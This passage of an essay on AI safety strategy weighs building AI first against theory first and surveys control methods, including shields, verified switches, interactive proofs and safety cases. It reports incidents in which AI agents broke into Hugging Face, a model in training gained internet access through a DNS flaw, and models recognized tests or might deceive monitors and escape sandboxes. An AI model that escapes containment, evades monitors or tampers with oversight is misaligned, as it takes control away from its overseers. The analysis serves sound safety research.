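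When a mistake can't be undone, even a moderate probability of disaster may be a good reason to wait, though it is fair to ask for evidence that disaster is likely and not just possible. Goertzel's uncertainty about the last premise doesn't make that probability small. His plan works if there is a long period in which AI systems are advanced enough for people to learn something about AGI from them but too weak to cause a disaster. The break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face in July 2026 partly fits this condition, because people noticed it, survived it and studied it. We can learn less from it about agents that could avoid being noticed.

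### Steam engines, reactors and rockets

People who want to build first naturally point to the steam engine. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the founding work of thermodynamics in 1824. Carnot developed his theory by thinking about engines that already existed. Boilers exploded and killed people, but each explosion was local and obvious, and engineers could still build a better boiler afterward. The comparison fits an AI system whose failures are also local, obvious and correctable, such as a household robot that breaks dishes.

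The first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, is a better example for the other side. A chain reaction grows if each neutron causes more than one new neutron on average, and dies out if it causes fewer. Fermi's team let this average reach about 1.0006, and the reaction doubled roughly every two minutes. It grew this slowly because a small share of the neutrons appear only seconds after the atoms split. If all of them had appeared at once, with a thousandth of a second per generation, the reaction would have doubled in little more than a second. Physicists had discovered these delayed neutrons in 1939, so Fermi's team knew in advance that they would have time to react.

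But the physicists also took measurements, first on smaller piles of uranium and graphite that couldn't sustain a reaction, and then on the full pile as they built it. A pile with k below 1 multiplies the neutrons from a steady source by 1/(1 − k), which is 10 at k = 0.9 and 100 at k = 0.99. The team could therefore tell that they were nearing the threshold before they reached it. AI developers can measure what a model does today, but no known formula or measurement shows how far it is from being able to escape control.

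MIRI's favourite comparison is with rockets. *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* distinguishes launching a rocket safely and choosing a landing site from making sure the rocket arrives there. It calls this last task rocket alignment and compares it to making an AI pursue the intended goal. In 2018, Yudkowsky turned the comparison into a dialogue set in a world where people have built rockets by trial and error but haven't discovered Newton's laws or calculus. Researchers there study how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever. Nobody needs such a cannonball, but anyone who can't work out its path doesn't understand rockets well enough to reach the Moon. MIRI saw its work on tiling agents in the same way.

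The dialogue explains why somebody might study such an unrealistic problem, but doesn't show that AI research is in this position. It also leaves out the main reason for urgency, since people can learn from a rocket that misses the Moon and launch another. The real Moon landing is a mixed precedent. The first attempt to land people succeeded, but only after earlier flights had tested most of the steps.

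In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Quintin Pope objects that machine learning isn't much like rocket science or computer security. Secure software has to withstand attackers, whereas a model in training has no comparable adversary. He thinks raising a child is a closer comparison, and people don't raise children with a security engineer's mindset. His objection is reasonable for current training methods if the model isn't trying to defeat them, but an agent that behaves well only because it recognizes a test is itself the adversary.

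Computer security has at least one precedent for studying a problem long before it appeared. According to *Groundwork for AGI safety engineering*, researchers successfully studied covert channels decades before anyone saw them used in the wild. A covert channel lets two programs exchange information by a route that nobody intended for communication. For example, one program can make the processor busy or idle, and the other can read this as ones and zeros. The researchers who studied covert channels already knew roughly what a computer would look like, though, and people who study AGI in advance can't assume they know this about AGI.

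### The cost of each order, and a staged approach

Theory that comes first may describe systems that nobody builds. Much of the work on AIXI and on agents that reason by proof has this problem, since developers went on to build large neural networks instead. Building first risks producing a dangerous system before anyone understands it. Irrelevant theory wastes years of research, while the harm from a dangerous system could be irreversible, so even a small chance of that harm may outweigh a large chance of wasted research. But if other people build AGI in the meantime, theorists who refuse to work on the kind of systems those people are building still face the risk of irreversible harm.

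*Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* recommends working on an ideal theory and on imperfect safety measures in parallel, because people are overconfident. An intuitive estimate of 99% that only one approach can work should count as about 70%. If that is right, the neglected approach has a 30% chance of being useful instead of 1%, which is too high to ignore.

A commenter on an online discussion with Yudkowsky in 2021 proposed a sequence of four stages:

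1. Researchers develop theoretical models.
2. They improve these with experiments, to get models that describe real systems.
3. Engineers design a system while keeping track of every difference between the model and reality, and make sure that the differences are small or don't matter.
4. They test the system in many ways, including formal verification. Each test has to be safe even if the system contains bugs that earlier tests couldn't have ruled out.

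Results from each stage can also change earlier stages. The commenter expects people to design architectures that make proofs easier, rather than prove things about architectures optimized only for performance. Part of a system might also act as a gatekeeper that requires safety proofs from the less trustworthy parts.

The Chicago reactor followed roughly this pattern, which avoids the worst features of both extremes. But the physicists had a theory that let them interpret their small experiments. For AI, the second stage may be the hardest, because researchers need to know which results from weak systems will still hold for strong ones. The sequence also takes time, which a competitor can save by going straight to engineering.

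### Where the two sides stand now

Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) records how Yudkowsky described his plan in October 2013. He said civilization wasn't handling the problem by itself, so he wanted to bring together people who could map out the theoretical problems ahead.

MIRI has since lost most of its hope in this plan. In late 2020, it announced that the research directions it added in 2017, which combined theory with programming, had largely failed. In January 2024, it made policy and public communication its priority because it considered alignment research extremely unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe. This history shows that the theory was harder than MIRI had hoped, but not that building first is safe. Yudkowsky and Soares concluded that nobody should build superintelligence for now, and they make that case to the public in their 2025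 book.

Goertzel has moved a little towards theory. His 2024 paper on metagoals calls for "an adaptive combination of theory and practice". By the time Shapira interviewed him in 2026 for *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he had spent much of the previous year on the mathematics of stable goals. Goertzel said he had convinced himself that a sufficiently capable system could keep its goals while modifying itself, partly because it could simulate the effects of a change before making it. But he couldn't show this for a system only just as intelligent as a person. He compared the problem to genetic algorithms, which are easier to analyse when the population is infinite. He thinks MIRI had much the same experience with its work on agents with nearly unlimited computing power. He would have preferred to solve the problem by theory, but no longer believes anyone can solve it by theory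 alone.

Goertzel's own experiments include OmegaClaw, an agent that combines a language model with symbolic memory and can rewrite its own code. It sometimes misunderstands what people want and has occasionally disabled itself. His team used to let it change the running system directly, but changes now go to a clone first. He also told Shapira that such an agent is much more interesting with internet access than when confined with limited data. The most informative experiments on such agents may therefore be the hardest to contain.

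The remaining disagreement is largely about the period between human-level AGI and superintelligence. This period worries Goertzel most, and his mathematics doesn't cover it. He expects human-level AGI by about 2029 and superintelligence perhaps only months later. A few months would leave little time for the cycle of experiment and theory he recommended in 2010, so researchers would have to learn most of what they need from weaker systems.

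## How can proofs and tests support one another?

If researchers have to learn most of what they need from weaker systems, they should learn as much as possible from each experiment. A theorem can help by showing which few quantities are worth measuring. Experiments can in turn keep researchers from trying to prove false claims.

### Prove a conditional theorem, then measure its premises

The machine from the section on verification is a simple example. At each step, its distance x from the target grows by a factor g, and a motor can push it back by at most 1. For any g between 1 and 2, one can prove that the controller brings the machine to its target if x starts below 1/(g − 1). This limit is 2 for g = 1.5 and about 1.67 for g = 1.6.

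With the theorem, engineers only have to measure g and how far from the target the machine usually starts, instead of trying many starting points. If g never exceeds 1.55 in their measurements, they can assume 1.6 to leave a margin.

Now suppose that the premises hold in 95% of runs, and that a theorem limits the chance of failure in those runs to one in a million. Then:

chance of failure ≤ 0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.05

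The theorem's premises hold in only 95% of runs, and the calculation has to assume that the other 5% all fail. The overall guarantee is therefore a failure rate of at most about 5%. A stronger theorem that limited failures to one in a billion would reduce this figure by less than one part in 50,000. Effort should go into the premises instead, because getting them to hold in 99% of runs would reduce it to about 1%.

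How the risk changes over repeated runs depends on what the 95% refers to. If the machine starts too far away in a random 5% of runs, the guarantee will almost certainly fail to cover at least one of 100 runs. But if the engineers are 95% confident that g is always below 1.6, the guarantee either covers every run or can't be relied on for any of them, so the chance that it doesn't apply stays at 5% however often the machine runs.

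Engineers can enforce some premises instead of measuring them. For example, the machine could check x before each run and start only if x is at most 1.6. The guarantee would then depend on the sensor and on g, which the engineers can't control but can keep measuring.

### Look for counterexamples before attempting a proof

Hypothesis, the library that Hatfield-Dodds maintains, does property-based testing. About a million developers use it. It works roughly as follows:

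1. A developer writes down a property that should hold for every input.
2. The tool generates inputs at random and runs the program on them.
3. If the property fails, the tool looks for a simpler input that also fails, and reports it.

For the whole-number version of the halving rule, the property might be "after 50 steps, the value is 2". Every starting value of 1 or below violates it, so the tool would find the fault almost immediately and probably report the input 0.

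Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes four things: the property, the specification of what a system does, the implementation, and reality. The testing tool Hypothesis checks the implementation directly against the property, so nobody has to write the specification, but it checks only the inputs it tries. Random search would almost certainly miss a fault that occurs only for the input 123,456,789. A constraint solver can often find such a fault by treating the condition in the code as an equation to solve, and Hypothesis can use a solver for some programs.

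The same method works for conjectures about architectures. Goertzel argued that his first metagoal, under which the changes in a system's goals keep shrinking, should make the dynamics a contraction. A researcher could simulate pairs of systems that obey the metagoal but whose goals change in random directions, and check whether each pair moves closer together. About half of the pairs would end up further apart, so the researcher could find the gap in Goertzel's argument with an afternoon of programming.

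Searching for counterexamples before attempting a proof is worthwhile even if the search often finds nothing. Suppose that a conjecture has a 50% chance of being false, that a proof attempt takes six months, and that one day of searching would expose 80% of false conjectures. The search then has a 40% chance of saving most of the six months. If it finds no counterexample, the probability that the conjecture is true rises from 50% to about 83%.

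### Let a small verified component overrule a large one

CompCert's checker for register assignments shows that a small verified program can make a large unverified one safe to use. The Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, applies this idea to machines that are already running. It combines a complex controller that nobody has verified, a simple controller that somebody has, and a verified switch. For the machine with g = 1.5, the complex controller could be a large neural network:

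1. The network reads x and proposes a push u.
2. The switch calculates 1.5x + u, which is where the push should take the machine.
3. If the result is between −1.85 and 1.85, the switch passes the push on to the motor.
4. Otherwise, the simple controller chooses the push.

Suppose outside disturbances can move the machine by at most 0.05 per step. If it starts within 1.9 of the target, it will stay within 1.9 forever, whatever the network proposes. Any push that the switch allows leaves the machine at most 1.85 from the target, and a disturbance can raise this to at most 1.85 + 0.05 = 1.9. In the worst case, the simple controller takes over at 1.9. A full push then brings the machine to 1.5 × 1.9 − 1 = 1.85, and a disturbance can again raise this to at most 1.9.

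The switch has to act early. If it acted only once the machine was 2.1 away, even a full push would leave the machine 2.15 away, and the distance would keep growing.

In reinforcement learning, researchers call a similar method shielding. Suppose a robot must not fall down a staircase, and a wet patch next to the stairs might make it slide down them no matter what it does. The designers start with the set of all places except the stairs. They remove every place where every available action might lead out of the set, and repeat this until nothing changes. This removes the wet patch, so the shield stops the robot from driving onto it. The designers need a model of the floor, but not of the robot's rewards or of how it learns. The guarantee holds from the first step of training, unlike one that holds only in the limit of learning.

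Both methods depend on the same conditions:

- The system starts inside the protected region.
- The model allows for everything the environment might do. In the example, a disturbance of 0.2 could take the machine from 1.9 to 2.05, where the simple controller can't bring it back.
- The switch or shield knows the true state. If the sensor shows 1.2 when x is 1.3, the switch will allow a push of 0.05, which takes the machine to 2. That is also too far away.
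- Every action passes through the switch or shield before it takes effect, and the learning system can't tamper with it.

Even then, the guarantee covers only safety. The network could hold the machine at 1.8 forever by pushing with −0.9 at every step, and the switch would never trigger. A robot that has always trained behind a shield may also have learned nothing about stairs, so removing the shield later could be dangerous.

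OpenAI has a cruder override called Control Room. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report from November 2026, it can halt the output of models in research jobs within 35 seconds of a stop command. OpenAI built it into the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't rely on each job to shut itself down. But Control Room acts only after someone or something has noticed a problem, and an agent that issues ten commands per second could issue 350 more before it stops.

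The same report describes a case where an action didn't pass through the barrier. On 20 September, a model in training got limited internet access by using a flaw in the network's settings for DNS, the system that translates web names into addresses. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

### Random checks on an untrusted prover

In an interactive proof, a verifier questions a prover who knows more or has more computing power, and who may be lying. *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (Carlson, 2021) gives an example from a textbook. The prover claims that two wallets have different colours, but the verifier is colour-blind and can't tell them apart. She puts them behind her back, swaps them or doesn't, and asks him which is which. If he can't see a difference either, he has to guess, so his chance of passing k rounds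 is 2⁻ᵏ, which is less than one in a million after 20 rounds.

This works because a liar has a 50% chance of failing each round. Many false claims are harder to expose. Suppose one program answers "yes" only if 20 switches are all on, and another always answers "no". They disagree on just one of 1,048,576 settings, and 1,000 random settings have only about a 0.1% chance of including it. Carlson describes a check that gets around this by turning each program into a formula that also accepts other numbers:

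1. Write 1 for "on" and 0 for "off". The first program becomes the product x₁ × x₂ × … × x₂₀, and the second becomes 0.
2. Choose each x at random from 0 to 60, and replace every result by its remainder after division by the prime number 61.
3. Compare the two results. The product is 0 only if one of the factors is 0, so the results differ with probability (60/61)²⁰, or about 72%.
4. Repeat with new random numbers. The chance of missing the difference ten times in a row is about three in a million.

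For other pairs of programs with 20 switches, the chance of missing a difference is at most 20/61 per round, as long as each program checks any switch at most once on the way to an answer. In Carlson's version, the prover calculates the two results, but a dishonest prover could report two equal numbers, so the verifier should do this arithmetic herself.

Carlson proposes using such methods to check AGI systems. People would verify the first generation, which would then verify the more powerful second generation, and so on. To make this possible, Carlson assigns a different prime number to each axiom and rule in the system that controls behaviour, and multiplies the primes along a path through that system. In the example of a cartoon robot, the path to the question "Is task ethical?" has the number 2 × 3 × 3 × 31 = 558. Since 558 is divisible by 31, the path includes the question.

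However, this doesn't show whether the robot answered the question correctly. Multiplication also loses the order of the steps, as Carlson notes, so a robot that acts first and asks afterwards gets the same number as one that asks first. That order matters a lot for safety, although it makes no difference when testing whether a number is prime.

Some of Carlson's procedures test randomly chosen behaviours. Their error halves with each round only if half of the behaviours would reveal the problem. If one behaviour in a million is unsafe, 20 random choices will almost certainly miss it. The check with 20 switches spreads a rare disagreement over most of the random inputs, but nobody knows a formula that does this for harmful behaviour.

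Using several provers that can't communicate makes interactive proofs more powerful, and Carlson suggests this for AGI as well. Such a proof also assumes that the provers are isolated, and tests can check that assumption. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company already has its strongest models try to contact agents they should be isolated from.

Carlson concedes that nobody can yet describe ethical axioms precisely in general, and calls the methods "necessary but not sufficient". Even "necessary" seems too strong, because the paper doesn't rule out other methods. Interactive proofs are more promising for narrow claims that already have a mathematical form, such as the claim that a remote server ran the right program. Comparing an AGI's ethics module with a protected reference copy, as Carlson proposes, is also a sensible way to detect tampering, though a match wouldn't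 show that the rest of the system obeys the module.

### Safety cases

A developer who has proofs, test results and run-time checks still has to explain why this evidence justifies using the system. Companies in safety-critical industries do this with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to decisions about developing AI systems as well as deploying them.

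For the machine with the switch, the top claim might be that it won't injure anyone during normal use in a certain factory. The argument could rest on three further claims:

- The machine can't reach anyone while it stays within 1.9 of its target. The evidence is a measurement of the distance to the safety fence.
- It stays within 1.9 if g, the disturbances and the sensor error are within their limits. The evidence is a proof, together with a check that the switch's code matches the model.
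- They are within their limits in this factory. The evidence consists of measurements and continuous monitoring.

Before making such an argument, safety engineers draw a boundary around the system and state the conditions in which people will use it. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that if the boundary is too small, nobody deals with some of the risks, and if it is too large, the designers become responsible for things they can't control. The factory machine has an obvious boundary, but it is unclear whether a program that an AI agent wrote and left running on somebody else's computer is part of the system. Long argues that using these methods on highly capable AI quickly raises unsolved scientific problems studied in agent foundations, the theory of what agents are and how they reason.

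In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

The technical guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, track whether models recognize tests, set thresholds for blocking a run, and keep uneditable records of what agents did.

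The journalist 卜 describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Several senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. A new finding that could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, triggers a plan to pause all affected runs. The same should happen when a premise of a theorem turns out to be false.

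The evidence in 卜's account comes from tests, monitoring and human review, not formal proofs. Proofs could support a few of the claims, for example that isolation software blocks every connection not on an approved list. Nobody can currently prove that training hasn't made a model deceptive.

OpenAI relies on several layers of protection so that one can stop a problem that another has missed. As with several versions of the same program, this helps less if the layers tend to fail together. For example, a model clever enough to deceive the monitors may also be good at escaping from a sandbox. A safety case that multiplies the layers' failure rates therefore needs evidence that the layers fail independently.

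At least one published sketch of a safety case does include a formal argument. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The developers train the agent by having two copies debate a question in front of a weaker judge. The case needs four claims:

- The agent has become good at debating.
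- An agent that is good at debating gives mostly honest answers.
- The agent stays about as honest in use.
- The company can tolerate some errors.

Theorems related to interactive proofs support the second claim by showing that, under idealized conditions, an honest debater can convince a judge who couldn't have worked out the answer alone. The developers need evidence from training and monitoring for the rest.

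In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) objects to letting companies deploy a model whenever they can convince outside auditors that it is safe. Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so the rule would block every such model if applied strictly. Westover expects auditors to face so much pressure that they will accept weak cases, and companies will continue as before "with a stamp of approval". Even a perfect test of deployment safety would come too late for some dangers, such as the theft of a model before its release.

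OpenAI's guidelines partly address the objection about timing, because they allow a model to be stopped during training, but they don't address the more fundamental objection. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that following all of the guidelines would be a great improvement but wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

### A staged plan for a many-module architecture

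Consider a hypothetical architecture with ten learning modules that use one another's results, and a gatekeeper that checks every command before it leaves the system. The designers claim that the modules will settle down after a disturbance and that the system will never exceed its permissions. de los Riscos and colleagues separate the structural guarantees of an architecture from the capabilities of an agent and from measurements of its performance. A plan could work through these roughly in that order:

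| Stage | Prove | Measure | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Theory and simulation | The modules settle if their influence on one another stays below a limit | Whether a random search finds counterexamples | No acceptable change to the design removes a counterexample |
| 2. Separate modules | Upper limits on each module's sensitivity | Typical sensitivity | The limits are too high for the theorem |
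| 3. Joined modules, without internet access | The gatekeeper passes on only permitted commands | Whether disturbances die out and whether attackers can get around the gatekeeper | A disturbance keeps growing, or a command gets out another way |
| 4. Larger versions | The earlier proofs cover the new size | Performance compared with written predictions, and how often the system recognizes tests | Results miss the predictions, or recognition exceeds a set threshold |
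| 5. Limited, supervised use | Nothing new | How often the premises fail | A premise fails |
| 6. Self-modification | Each change keeps the premises true | Performance on new tasks | A change affects the gatekeeper, the monitors or the scoring |

The theorem for the first stage could be proved with a contraction argument. Suppose there are ten modules, and a difference in a module's own state is multiplied by at most 0.5 in its next state, while a difference in any other module's state adds at most 0.05 times its size. A joint update then multiplies the largest difference by at most 0.5 + 9 × 0.05 = 0.95, so the modules settle. The guarantee holds for at most ten modules of this kind, because an eleventh would raise the bound to 1.

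In the second stage, engineers can change one module's output slightly and record how much another module responds. But the largest response they observe may be smaller than the largest possible one. If one of the 90 influences is really 0.11, the total for that module is 1.01 and the theorem doesn't apply. Verifiers for neural networks can prove upper limits for small modules, and the designers can build larger ones from layers whose sensitivity has a known limit. A total above 1 doesn't prove that the system is unstable, and the team could look for a better theorem, but it shouldn't use this one to justify joining the modules.

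The third stage resembles OpenAI's current practice of training frontier models without live internet access while other models try to break out. The proof covers only commands that pass through the gatekeeper, so these attacks should concentrate on routes around it. OpenAI also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The hypothetical team could hold a similar review between each stage and the next, for all six stages, and write down the stopping rules before anyone sees the results.

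In the fifth stage, if every premise holds in 3,000 independent tasks, the team can be 95% confident that the premises fail in at most 0.1% of such tasks. If the theorems allow a further one-in-a-million chance of failure, the overall limit is still about 0.1% per task. A system that does 1,000 tasks a day could therefore be unprotected about once a day, so the team should allow only tasks where people can tolerate and repair a failure.

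In the sixth stage, the system checks a proposed change against the premises before running any benchmarks. If the change raises one influence from 0.05 to 0.11, the system rejects it, even if the new version would have scored better on every task.
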